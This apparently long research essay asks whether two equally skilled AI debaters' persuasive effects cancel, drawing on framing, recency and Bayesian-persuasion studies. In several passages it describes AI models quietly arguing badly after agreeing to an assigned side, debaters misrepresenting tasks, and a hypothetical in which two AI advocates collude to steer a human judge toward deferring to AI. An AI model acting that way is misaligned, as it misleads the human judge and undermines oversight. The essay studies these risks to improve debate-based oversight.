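GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it tried to promote the theories in only 21.4% of the conversations in which Costello and colleagues told it to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined in most of the rest. The people it was supposed to convince ended up believing their theory 14 points less. If two copies of GPT-5.2 had been assigned to opposite sides, the judge would usually have heard both argue against the theory.

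Few people would object to that when the question is about chemtrails, but on a disputed question it gives the company that makes the model a good deal of power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides have the most capable AI, its supplier can tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the model will argue for. This can happen even if everyone has the same access to the model.

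Suppose a company trains its model not to argue that having children is wrong, perhaps because it worries about vulnerable users. If the model refuses outright, the judge at least knows that one side is missing. It's worse if the model agrees and then argues badly. Costello and colleagues read 60 conversations in which GPT-4o, under the accuracy rule, had failed to promote a theory as instructed. Often it had started laying out accurate facts and drifted into arguing the other way. A judge who saw an advocate do this might well conclude that the position was indefensible, when the cause was how the company had trained the model.

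Hiring the two advocates from different companies would help if the companies had different policies, but someone would then have to check whether the advocates were equally capable. The main attraction of using copies is that they make this check unnecessary.

### When both copies hold the same opinion

A model may also be less persuasive when it argues against its own opinion. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the 2025 study that rated debaters by their wins, tested this on questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether someone who dislikes loud noises should forbid a roommate, an aspiring musician, from practising at home. Others asked for opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

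The researchers asked four models 300 questions, five times each, and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and threw out any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The models debated these in pairs, each arguing both sides, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge. All four models had higher ratings when they defended what they already believed. In the debates where the models took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 were almost equally persuasive when defending their own views. Sonnet 4's overall rating was much lower than o3's because it did so much worse when arguing against its view.

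This is a particular problem for identical advocates, because two copies of a model have the same beliefs. If the model has a settled opinion about the happy-lives question, one copy will defend that opinion and the other will attack it, however alike the copies are. The effect helps the better answer if the model's opinion is right, and helps the worse answer just as much if it is wrong. The researchers interpret it as helping the better answer, and see it as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

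Another possible explanation for the result is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. If all five models absorbed similar opinions in training, a debater defending its own belief would often be defending the judge's too. In debates, the judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of who argued for it. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part.

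In a further test, GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that one model had written for opposite sides of a question. It wasn't told which side the model believed, and it rated the arguments against that belief as clearer and more relevant. If models lost those debates because they argue badly for things they don't believe, those arguments should have been rated worse. The arguments seem to have been good enough, and the models seem to have lost because of the side they were defending.

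Identical advocates have unequal effects under either explanation, but the two explanations predict different results with a human judge. If a model is more persuasive when it believes what it argues, it should have the same advantage with people. If the advantage comes from the judge's opinions, it goes to whichever advocate the human already leans towards. The study can't settle which explanation is right, because it had no human judges and the researchers describe their measure of beliefs as relatively weak.

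Having each model argue both sides stops an easier side from distorting the ratings, which is partly why the researchers did it. It's a good way to find out which model debates better. But a person who wants an answer to one question hears one debate, in which one advocate has the easier side throughout. If both advocates are copies of the same model, repeating the debate with them swapped wouldn't help, because the copies are identical and the same side would still be easier to argue.

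Letting the models choose their sides causes a different problem. Models rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description of the judge. But when the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's belief, such as a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice, the model often chose to defend the view that judge would like. An unpopular answer might then have no advocate unless somebody assigned one.

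### Whether the judge is listening

The participants in all the human experiments had agreed to read what an AI wrote to them. Outside the laboratory, a persuader first has to get people's attention. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that this is why AI's success in experiments hasn't shown up in politics.

Tadepalli's main example is the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of that but lost heavily, and Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message got a reply from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and only 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Foreign influence operations have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on such operations, none of the five described scored above 2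 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The election results are weak evidence by themselves, since adverts differ from conversations and many other things affect how a party performs relative to its polls. The reply rate is more informative because it implies that only two or three per thousand targeted voters had a long exchange with the chatbot, so even a very persuasive chatbot could have changed few votes.

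Simon also thinks that attention is the bottleneck, and cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included. That is not dramatically cheaper than traditional campaigning, at $100. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, agrees that AI's advantage in the lab probably doesn't carry over to the real world. Linch adds that we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. If so, it would also be hard to certify that two AIs are equally persuasive.

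The field evidence means that equal skill does little to make persuasion cancel out unless exposure is also equal. Suppose two rival campaigns use the same chatbot to text every voter, and each gets replies from 1.7% of them, independently of the other. About 3.4% of voters then talk to at least one chatbot, but only about 3 in 10,000 talk to both, so more than 99% of those who talk to a chatbot hear just one side. The overlap would be larger if people who answer one campaign's texts also tend to answer the other's. The two campaigns' effects might balance in the vote totals, which is roughly what Jones and Bergen had in mind, but almost nobody would have had an opposing advocate to protect them. If one campaign could afford to reach twice as many voters, it would have about twice the total effect with an identical AI.

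A formal debate solves this problem by putting both advocates in front of the same person, but it also recreates the conditions under which AI has been most persuasive. Like the participants in the experiments, the judge has set aside time, reads long messages and expects to learn something from them. Lack of interest protected the voters who ignored the campaign chatbots, but a judge who listens carefully to both sides does not have that protection.

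## Whether opposite persuasive effects add and subtract

When both advocates have the judge's attention, cancellation also requires their effects to combine like ordinary numbers. In its plainest form, the assumption is:

**final view = starting view + *a* + *b***

Here *a* and *b* are the advocates' pushes on the judge, each combining the merits of the case with the advocate's skill. The formula rests on three assumptions about messages. First, a message has the same effect whatever the judge's view beforehand. Second, that effect doesn't depend on what else the judge has heard. Third, opposing messages move the judge in opposite directions along the same line, so after a push one way, an equal push the other way undoes it.

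A full test needs four groups of people: one hears nothing, one hears only A, one hears only B, and one hears both. If effects add, the change in the last group equals the sum of the changes in the two groups that hear only one side. Few experiments include all four groups.

### Ceilings and diminishing returns

Suppose a judge rates their confidence in A's answer at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each advocate's case can move that rating 40 points in the advocate's favor. If B speaks first, the rating falls to 30 and A brings it back to 70. If A speaks first, the rating can rise only to 100, and B then lowers it to 60, 10 points below where it started. The two effects therefore cancel only when B speaks first.

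Sometimes the only problem is the measurement. The judge's conviction may have kept rising after their rating reached the top of the scale, and B's argument would then bring it back to 70. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. But conviction itself can also have a limit. A judge who is already convinced may stop reading, so the rest of A's argument has no effect.

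Ceilings also make it harder to check that two advocates are equally persuasive. Suppose a judge starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and A could move the judge up by 60 points while B could move the judge down by 90. If the judge hears only one of them, A takes the judge to 100 and B takes the judge to 0. Each moves the judge 50 points, so they look equally persuasive. Superhuman persuaders would reach the ends of the scale more often than anyone else, so this test would be least reliable for them.

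Arguments can also lose force as they accumulate. Suppose the first argument a judge hears moves them 8 points and each later one moves them half as far as the one before. If the halving happens separately for each side, three arguments apiece move the judge 14 points each way and cancel. But if each argument halves the effect of the next regardless of which side makes it, perhaps because the judge is getting tired, the order matters. An advocate who makes all three arguments first gets 14 points and the opponent gets less than 2. If they take turns, the first speaker gets 10.5 points and the second gets 5.25.

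Judging by the pattern Hackenburg and colleagues found in the number of claims, real arguments probably don't lose force that quickly. But they studied one-sided conversations, so we can't tell from that pattern whether A's claims use up some of the attention that B's would have received.

### Opposing messages heard together

Political scientists have studied opposing messages mainly through framing experiments. A frame presents an issue in a way that emphasizes some considerations over others. For example, a plan to limit building around a city can be presented as a matter of preserving open space or of housing prices.

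Dennis Chong and James Druckman's *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) used that issue and the question of whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. The study varied how many frames people saw, which side the frames supported, and whether each frame was strong or weak, meaning how compelling people found it. Strong opposing frames tended to offset each other when people heard them together. Repeating a weak frame did not make it more persuasive.

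The first result supports cancellation. *Framing politics* (Lecheler, 2010) recounts Chong and Druckman's finding that competition tends to make people think about the merits of the alternatives, which makes them more likely to reject the weaker frame. A weak frame would then have a smaller effect beside a better frame than it has alone. This contradicts the second part of the assumption, but it favors the merits-only reading.

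Lecheler also describes an earlier experiment, by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004), that is closer to the return-to-baseline reading. When participants saw two competing frames at once, the frames had less influence than usual and participants' existing beliefs had more. Lecheler connects this with a tendency to protect or even strengthen prior attitudes when faced with contrary evidence. People who do this may end up where they started because they discounted both messages, but the average opinion would look the same if the messages had offset each other.

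The broader literature also finds that competition shrinks framing effects. Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes overall, but only small ones in studies where people saw competing frames. A small remaining effect is equally compatible with opposing effects adding together, since they are rarely exactly equal, and with people paying less attention to either side.

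In an experiment on climate change, the effects of two opposing messages did not simply add and subtract. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* asked 2,167 people to estimate the level of agreement among scientists that humans are causing climate change. It included the four groups needed to test whether the effects add, which were people who saw a message stating the scientific consensus, a message disputing it, both, or neither. The consensus message alone raised estimates by about 20 percentage points, and the disputing message alone lowered them by 9. If the effects added, people who saw both would have ended about 11 points above where they began, but the disputing message cancelled the whole gain.

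The disputing message therefore took away about 20 points from people who had just learned of the consensus and 9 from people who hadn't. This is plausibly because the message was partly a reply, so it had less effect on people who had never seen the statement it answered. Someone who averages the positions they hear, instead of adding up the effects of each message, would also drop further from a higher starting point.

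The two messages had very unequal effects when people saw them separately, but seeing both still returned people to the baseline, erasing the effect of the true message. A judge ending where they began therefore does not prove that the advocates were equally persuasive.

The effect of the disputing message changed again when people were first warned about politically motivated attempts to spread misinformation. The warning protected part of what they had learned about the consensus. So the same message can have very different effects, depending on what comes before it.

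The correction experiment by Costello and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the effects of opposing AI persuaders cancel. A second GPT-4o slightly more than reversed the effect of the first, which is close to cancellation. But people had also read a notice about the first AI, and nobody knows how much of the reversal was due to that notice.

### The same messages days apart

Chong and Druckman separated the messages in time in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). One experiment was again about urban growth, and the other was about the Patriot Act, the American law that widened government surveillance powers after the September 2001 attacks. Competing messages neutralised each other when people received them at the same time. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had decayed.

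People who processed the information deliberately were an exception. In the Patriot Act experiment, Chong and Druckman encouraged some participants to do this by having them rate how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law. Others rated how dynamic the wording was, which kept them reading without asking them to form an opinion. Deliberate processors held on to the view they formed first and gave earlier messages more weight than later ones. People who judge more carefully may therefore still weigh the two sides unequally, favouring the first speaker instead of the last.

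Lecheler studied the effect of the delay in more detail, with 1,324 people from a representative Dutch panel. Everyone read an article about investment in Bulgaria and Romania, which had recently joined the European Union. The article stressed either the opportunities for the EU market or the risks. People rated the economic benefits on a seven-point scale, then rated them again after 15 minutes, a day, a week or two weeks. Before the second rating, some read another article with the same slant, some read one with the opposite slant, and some read nothing more. Only 6% had come across other news on the subject in the meantime, so outside coverage had little effect on the results.

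The table gives average support among those who read opposing articles, first after one article and then after both.

| Delay | Opportunity article, then risk article | Risk article, then opportunity article |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.10, then 3.86 | 2.71, then 3.33 |
| One day | 4.14, then 3.81 | 3.32, then 3.92 |
| One week | 4.45, then 3.97 | 3.39, then 4.03 |
| Two weeks | 4.46, then 3.51 | 3.38, then 3.94 |

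In every row, the second article moved people in its own direction. The shift was statistically significant at all four delays when the opportunity article came second, and at one and two weeks when the risk article came second. Lecheler takes this as evidence of a recency effect, in which the latest message has the most influence. The published version of the study, *What a difference a day makes* (2013), draws the same conclusion and adds that people who know more about politics are less prone to the effect.

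The conclusion looks too strong, because a second, opposing article would also move people back if the effects added. Recency further predicts that people who have read both articles will end up with different scores depending on which came last. The two orders produced nearly the same scores after a day (3.81 and 3.92) and after a week (3.97 and 4.03). The first article seems to have had slightly more influence after 15 minutes, and the second after two weeks. This shift would be expected if early messages fade, but the groups contained only 21 to 41 people and both gaps could easily be chance.

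The evidence that opposite effects add is stronger when the four delays are combined. People who read only the article about opportunities averaged 4.3, and those who read only the article about risks averaged 3.2, so the halfway point is about 3.8. People who read both averaged 3.8 in one order and 3.9 in the other. This is roughly where they would be if equal and opposite effects had cancelled, but the halfway point is only a guess at the baseline because every group read at least one article. No group read both articles together, which would have shown whether the delay made a difference.

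Repetition fits the adding formula much less well, because a second article with the same slant had far less effect than the first. The first article moved people somewhat more than half a point from the halfway point. A second article with the opposite slant moved them by about as much, but one with the same slant added only about 0.1. Lecheler's thesis describes this as repetition consolidating the effect. The 2013 version says that repetition does not systematically strengthen the effect, though it can when the gap between exposures is short.

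Repetition can still affect whether a claim seems true. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which people who accept climate science saw some claims more than once. Seeing a claim again made it seem truer, and the increase was about as large for sceptical claims as for scientific ones. This needn't contradict the framing results, since a claim can seem truer while remaining irrelevant. The effect may still matter in debates, because an advocate often has to restate a false claim to refute it.

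Other experiments show more clearly that the effects of messages fade. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood varied what Americans read about climate change over a four-round survey, with 2,898 people taking part in the last round. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) reports that science articles made beliefs more accurate at first, but that the improvement decayed over time and was also weakened by sceptical opinion articles. Porter told GW Today, his university's news site, that such articles left the benefits "all but eliminated". An audience can therefore return to its old view because an opponent spoke or because time passed, and researchers who survey it only at the end can't tell which was the cause.

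A modest amount of fading can change a verdict. In the earlier log-odds example, both advocates push with a strength of 4 and the merits favour A by 0.5. If A speaks some days before B and its push has faded by a quarter when the judge decides, the judge's confidence in A's answer is 38% instead of 62%. If both speak on the same day and the judge decides later, their pushes still cancel as long as they fade at the same rate.

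Opposite persuasive effects may not add and subtract, because they may fade at different rates. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* tested how long protective warnings last by exposing people to misinformation immediately, about 10 days or about 30 days after the warning. Warnings given as text or video could still work after a month, while those given through a game faded sooner. Two cases equally persuasive on the day of a debate could be unequal a month later, for instance if one contains a memorable story and the other is mostly figures.

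### Pushes that point the same way

So far each push has been a single number, positive or negative. But a case usually changes more than one belief, so a push has a direction as well as a size. Suppose A moves the judge by +5 on the question in dispute and by +3 on some second belief, while B moves the judge by −5 and +3. In the usual notation:

**(+5, +3) + (−5, +3) = (0, +6)**

The advocates' effects on the disputed part cancel completely. On the second belief, where the advocates agree, the judge moves twice as far as either would have moved them alone. The judge therefore doesn't return to the baseline, even though the effects add exactly as assumed here.

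This could easily happen in a moral example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones, a technician, is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. The only way to rescue him quickly is to interrupt a World Cup match that a huge number of people are watching. Suppose A says that the station should stop the broadcast because Jones's agony outweighs all the viewers' disappointment combined. B says that it should wait until the match is over because, with so many viewers, their total disappointment outweighs his agony.

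A and B disagree about which total is larger. Both assume that the question can be answered by adding up welfare (how well people's lives are going) across people and comparing the totals. Scanlon rejects this assumption and thinks the station should rescue Jones however many people are watching.

The first number in each push represents the judge's view of which total is larger, and the second represents the judge's confidence that totals decide such cases. Suppose a judge starts with Scanlon's view, and so is sure that Jones should be rescued, but has no opinion about which total is larger. If the debate persuades this judge to accept totals as the test, the judge will no longer know whether to rescue Jones. A and B were equally persuasive on the question they disputed, but the debate still moved the judge a long way toward B's side.

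A judge who already believed in adding up welfare would not have moved. So the damage from a shared premise depends on whether the judge had accepted it beforehand. A judge who hadn't may come to accept it without noticing, because people usually look hardest at the claims the two sides dispute. When both sides rely on another claim without comment, it is natural to assume that anyone who has thought about the subject accepts it.

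A skilled version of A should attack the premise in this case, because doing so would win the debate. The judge is more likely to accept the premise if A never thinks to question it, which is a particular risk when both advocates are copies of one model with the same training. The premise can also go unchallenged because attacking it would help neither side, or because both advocates gain if the judge believes it.

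One of Lecheler's two articles stressed opportunities and the other stressed risks, but both presented Bulgaria and Romania joining the EU as a matter of economic consequences for its market. Neither covered what the EU owed the two countries or what membership might do for democracy there. Using two versions of one frame was sensible because it made the effects comparable. But the survey measured only what people thought of the economic benefits, so it would not have shown whether reading both articles made people more inclined to see the whole subject as an economic one.

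There is some reason to expect such an effect. Lecheler cites work by Claes de Vreese and Hajo Boomgaarden suggesting that positively or negatively slanted frames change how much people support something, while neutral frames are more likely to change how they interpret it. When two slanted frames oppose each other, the slants may cancel, leaving what the frames have in common to work like a neutral frame.

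Experiments on climate messages show that one message can move several beliefs by different amounts. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* measured people's estimates of the scientific consensus, their trust in scientists, and other climate attitudes. The messages changed the estimates most. Telling people about the consensus offset the effect of misleading coverage on their estimates, but among strong supporters of free markets it also reduced trust in both mainstream and contrarian scientists. A researcher who measured only the estimates would have reported that the two messages cancelled out, and missed the loss of trust.

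The misleading message in that experiment was "false balance", meaning news coverage that gives contrarian scientists the same standing as mainstream ones. It made people think that scientists agree less than they do. A debate between two equally skilled advocates also presents the two sides as equals. Whatever A and B say, seeing them side by side may lead the judge to think the question is close. If it isn't, that impression pushes the judge towards the middle, and neither advocate has any particular duty to mention it.

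### What a debate format can repair

Fading is the easiest of these problems to fix. The organisers can show the judge both cases in one sitting and ask for an immediate verdict. Chong and Druckman found that competing messages neutralise each other under this condition. If the question is important enough to justify a delay, the judge can reread both cases before deciding.

Even if each advocate writes a closing statement without seeing the other's, so that neither gets an unanswered reply, the judge will still read one of the two first. With many judges, half can hear the debate in each order. Unlike a human judge, a single AI judge can hear the debate in one order, then start afresh with no memory of it and hear the other, and the organisers can average the two verdicts. Averaging doesn't always return the judge to the baseline, however. In the earlier example with a ceiling, the two orders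 left the judge at 70 and 60, and the average of 65 is still 5 points below the baseline.

No format can make a message's effect independent of what the other side says, and it would be a mistake to try, because the 2018 debate proposal depends on replies being more useful after the claim they answer than alone. Whether replies undo false claims more thoroughly than true ones is what matters. The climate experiment gives reason for concern, since its misleading reply completely undid a true claim.

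None of these measures removes the effect of a premise that both advocates share, because equal time, swapped order and simultaneous closing statements only remove differences between the advocates. Making the advocates more persuasive doesn't help either, and may make things worse. If both pushes in the two-part example become ten times as strong, the disputed part still comes to 0, but the shared part grows from +6 to +60.

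The organisers could add a third advocate told to attack whatever the other two assume. This would work for assumptions that the third advocate can recognise as assumptions. The belief that welfare adds up across people is plausibly one of these, because philosophers have long argued about it. A third advocate would help much less with an assumption that nobody has yet thought to question, especially if it is another copy of the same model.

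## Whether the advocates' interests are fully opposed

An advocate may be able to undo every push its opponent makes and still choose not to, because some of those pushes may suit it too. The cancellation claim therefore needs the contest between them to be zero-sum. (The payoffs can add up to any fixed total, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.)

The 2018 debate proposal by Irving and colleagues relies on the agents having opposed interests. They conclude that rewarding both agents when both are honest seems to make matters worse. The scheme depends on each agent pointing out the flaws in the other's arguments, and an agent has less reason to do so if the two share a reward.

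Economists have studied opposed persuaders who control the evidence, and under some conditions the judge ends up better off than if the persuaders had cancelled each other out.

### Evidence that nobody can fake

In the main model, *Bayesian persuasion*, an advocate chooses what evidence to produce before anyone knows how it will turn out, and can't hide or fake the result. A drug company that must publish whatever its trial finds is in roughly this position. It can design the trial to favor the drug, but the judge knows the design and updates by Bayes' rule.

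The standard example of Bayesian persuasion is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, add a defence attorney. The judge starts out 30% sure that the defendant is guilty and convicts if that rises to at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence attorney wants an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

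Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. The best investigation for a prosecutor working alone points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The investigation proves the other 40 innocent.

| Who investigates | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor alone | 60 | 70 |
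| Defence alone | 0 | 70 |
| Both | 30 | 100 |

The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty people, even though the judge understands exactly how the investigation works. The judge does no better than if they had acquitted everyone. A defence attorney working alone would investigate nothing, and the judge would acquit everyone. When both attorneys investigate, the judge learns the truth about every defendant.

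### Why opposed advocates reveal the truth

Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, work out when this happens. In their model, the advocates have zero-sum payoffs and choose their investigations at the same time. The investigations are independent, as when each side hires its own experts and they don't coordinate. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no advocate could do better by changing only its own. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium if and only if the advocates' payoffs are "globally nonlinear".

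There is always an equilibrium in which the judge learns the truth, even if neither advocate wants that outcome, because once one of them has revealed everything, the other can't take it back. Opposed interests rule out the equilibria in which the judge stays in doubt, so the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium.

In the trial, either attorney could choose an investigation that reveals the truth, which would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor won't accept fewer and the defence won't accept more, so every equilibrium must produce 30 on average.

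Now suppose the defence chooses an investigation whose most favourable result still leaves the judge 10% sure of guilt (odds of 1 to 9). The prosecutor can respond with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for one in nine of the innocent. A result pointing to guilt multiplies the odds by nine, which takes the judge from 10% to 50%. The judge convicts all 30 guilty defendants and about 8 innocent ones, so the defence would have done better to reveal the truth.

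If the defence leaves only 1% doubt about a defendant's innocence, the prosecutor can still gain a little, but needs a more accurate investigation that wrongly points to only one in 99 innocent defendants. The gain disappears only when the defence completely clears every innocent defendant, and then the judge knows that everyone else is guilty.

The prosecutor can exploit doubt because the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the judge's confidence reaches 50%. The "globally nonlinear" condition holds if, for every pair of possible truths, at least one advocate's payoff does not plot as a straight line as the judge moves from being certain of one to being certain of the other.

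A designer could build in this exception by accident. Suppose each advocate's reward is the judge's final confidence in its answer, such as 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B. Plotted against the judge's confidence, this reward is a straight line. A rational judge's confidence, averaged over many cases, stays at its starting value whatever evidence the advocates reveal, so each advocate expects the same reward from revealing everything as from revealing nothing. Irving and colleagues mention smooth scores as a possible replacement for win-or-lose verdicts, but a smooth score like this one would remove the incentive to settle the question. A yes-or-no verdict gives the advocates a reason to remove doubt, although in the log-odds model it was a weakness because a tiny edge could decide it.

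When a question has more than two possible answers, the judge may learn only enough to make the right decision. Ravindran and Cui imagine an oil lobby and an environmental group commissioning reports for a politician, who acts as the judge. The threat from climate change is low, medium or high, and the politician can pass no law, a weak law or a strong one. If the politician would want the strong law for both a medium and a high threat, then in some equilibria the politician doesn't learn which of the two it is. Neither lobby cares about the difference, because the decision is the same.

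This strongly supports the merits-only reading and contradicts a return to baseline. The judge in the trial starts at 30% and finishes at either 0% or 100%. Only the average over all 100 defendants is still 30%. The mechanism also differs. Skill in slanting the evidence stops mattering because the opponent removes any doubt an advocate could exploit, whereas in the log-odds formula two equal pushes offset each other.

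The result doesn't require perfect opposition either. Ravindran and Cui show that as payoffs approach zero-sum, the information in every equilibrium approaches the full truth, provided the payoffs are still globally nonlinear in the limit. They don't extend this to payoffs that are far from zero-sum.

### What each advocate is able to show

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition is sure not to leave the judge with less information than collusion would, whatever the advocates want, exactly when the available evidence is "Blackwell-connected". This means that each advocate, whatever the others have revealed, can act alone to bring about any more informative result that all of them could have produced together.

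Ravindran and Cui's advocates don't meet this condition, because independent experts can't tailor their evidence to each result the other side gets. The theorem shows that zero-sum advocates don't need that much control.

Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which competition reduces information. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy the better one only if it will probably work. Each company can either let customers find out whether its own drug works for them or reveal nothing. If neither reveals anything, each sells to 25% of customers. If both let customers find out, each sells to 34%, so colluding companies would both do this. Competing companies both reveal nothing, because a company that reveals alone sells to only 20% of customers while its rival sells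 to 40%.

If each company could also test its rival's drug, it would want to publish the results, and full revelation would be an equilibrium. A debate should therefore let each advocate present evidence about the other's claims as well as its own.

Competition can reduce information even when interests are fully opposed, if the advocates have a narrow enough choice of evidence. Ravindran and Cui construct a case in which the judge's belief starts at 50% and either advocate alone would move it to about 25% or 75%. When both take part, each chooses a nearly uninformative investigation to stop the other from reaching its target, and the judge's belief ends between about 47% and 53%. The payoffs in this case are contrived, but under a more natural restriction, where each side can repeat one imperfect test as often as it likes or reveal the truth outright, the judge typically still learns enough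 to decide correctly.

Limits on how much each side can say may also cause problems. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders*, Gundogan and Bastopcu (2026) study a receiver who relies on reports from two senders to track a changing state, such as whether a machine is faulty. The reports are always true, but each sender has a limited capacity and chooses how often to report each state. One sender wants the receiver to believe "faulty" all the time, while the other wants the receiver to believe "working", which the receiver would assume without reports.

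The receiver will follow the reports only if enough of them are "working" reports. If the second sender supplies a few of these, the first can supply fewer and use the spare capacity for "faulty" reports, so a little opposition helps the first sender. The second sender does best either by reporting as much as it can or by reporting nothing, depending on the two capacities. If it reports nothing, the receiver does no better than with no reports at all. So an advocate with completely opposed interests may decide not to oppose, which is a possible drawback of the word limits that would otherwise help keep two advocates equal.

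### What else the theorem needs, and what people do

The theorem depends on four things that a real debate may lack:

- The judge is rational, understands how each side chose its evidence, and can process all of it at no cost. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that no advocate in their own models can "drown out" another with useless messages.
- The judge and the advocates share a common prior, meaning that they start with the same probabilities.
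- There is a fact for the evidence to reveal. An investigation can show that a defendant is innocent, but it's unclear what investigation could show that creating happy lives is wrong.
- The advocates can choose from a rich range of evidence, and they can't fake the results.

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested a simple version on 197 students. A box held three red balls and seven blue ones, and a receiver had to guess the colour of a ball drawn at random. A sender, who earned money only if the receiver guessed red, chose a perfect detector, a noisy one that sometimes reported blue balls as red, or no detector. In another version of the game, a second sender, who wanted the receiver to guess blue, then chose a detector too. Nobody could alter a detector's reading in either version.

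An ideal guesser using the evidence would have been right 87.9% of the time with one sender and 95.6% with two. The receivers' actual success rate rose from 86% to 93%. Theory predicted that the first sender would switch to the perfect detector. The noisy detector's share fell by 18 percentage points, but it remained the most popular choice. About three-quarters of the improvement came from the evidence the second sender added, and the rest from the first sender revealing more. The perfect and noisy detectors earned the first sender about the same in practice, because the other players didn't always respond in the way that would have punished the first sender for choosing the noisy one.

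The benefit disappeared in an experiment where senders could lie. In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) showed senders a number and had them report it to a decision-maker, who had to guess whether it was positive or negative. The senders could misreport the number, but bigger lies cost more. Decision-makers did no better with two opposed senders than with one. Each sender misled them less often, but total spending on lying roughly doubled. The earlier experiments that Albertazzi and colleagues review also had mixed results.

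Theory gives some reason to expect this. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) finds that competition can restrain one source while leading the other into costly misreporting. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about AI debaters. In its model, competing debaters send messages that carry no information, so the judge's expected error is the same as without a debate. Its transcripts include dishonest debaters who misrepresent the task or sound far too confident. It proposes rewarding both debaters for reducing the judge's uncertainty about the right answer. But calculating that reward exactly requires knowing the right answer, which nobody knows for the questions debate is meant to address.

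An AI advocate in a text debate is more like the senders who could lie than the ones with detectors, because it can invent a source or misdescribe an argument, and the judge may not be able to check. The theorem's favorable result therefore applies most clearly to debates in which the judge can verify the evidence.

### When both advocates want the same thing

Gentzkow and Kamenica change the trial to show what happens when the attorneys also share an interest. The defendant is now a confessed terrorist, and the only question is whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or through torture. The attorneys still disagree about the conviction, but neither wants terrorist groups to learn about the CIA's methods.

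If the attorneys care only a little about secrecy, they still reveal everything. If they care more, the judge may learn only part of the truth, and if they care a great deal, neither wants to reveal anything. These changes occur at secrecy weights of 4 and 25. At a weight of 16, one equilibrium leaves the judge believing that guilt is 25% likely in nine cases out of ten and 75% likely in the tenth. The judge is then right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for acquitting everyone and 100% if the attorneys were fully opposed.

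AI advocates in a debate could have a similar shared interest. Suppose each advocate values winning at 1 and losing at 0, but the judge can also reach a third verdict, which is to stop weighing the arguments and defer to AI advisers from now on. Suppose each advocate values this verdict at 0.8, perhaps because both want AI systems to have more influence. An even chance of winning is worth only 0.5 to each, so both would prefer the third verdict.

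Each advocate wants the judge to defer unless its own chance of winning is above 80%. The two chances add up to 100%, so both want the judge to defer whenever A's chance is between 20% and 80%. Evenly matched advocates are in the middle of that range, so making them equally capable, as cancellation requires, makes it more likely that both want deference. In a badly mismatched pair, the stronger one would want the judge to decide.

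The advocates may still be fully opposed on the original question, and their pushes may cancel exactly. But if A says something that makes deference more attractive, B would lower its own expected payoff by arguing against it, because each 10-point rise in the chance of deference is worth 0.03 to each advocate. The result resembles that of a premise both sides share, except that here each advocate might see the problem and have no reason to mention it.

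Suppose the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that AI advisers deserve deference, and will defer if that probability reaches 50%. Both advocates want the judge to defer, so together they can do what the prosecutor did alone and get the judge to defer 60% of the time, twice as often as is justified. Each advocate's expected payoff is 0.68, compared with 0.59 if the judge knew the truth. This is an equilibrium because neither advocate gains by revealing more. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) observes that several perfectly aligned senders are nearly the same as one.

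### Where shared interests might come from

The designer could reward each advocate 0.5 for deference, the third verdict, instead of 0.8. The payoffs would then always add up to 1, and the advocates would be opposed again. This works if the advocates care only about the rewards the designer sets, but they may not. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that a debater can perform well at its task while pursuing other objectives through the way it constructs its arguments. Adding a reward for accuracy is not enough in general, because the debater may gain more from the other objective than it loses in reward.

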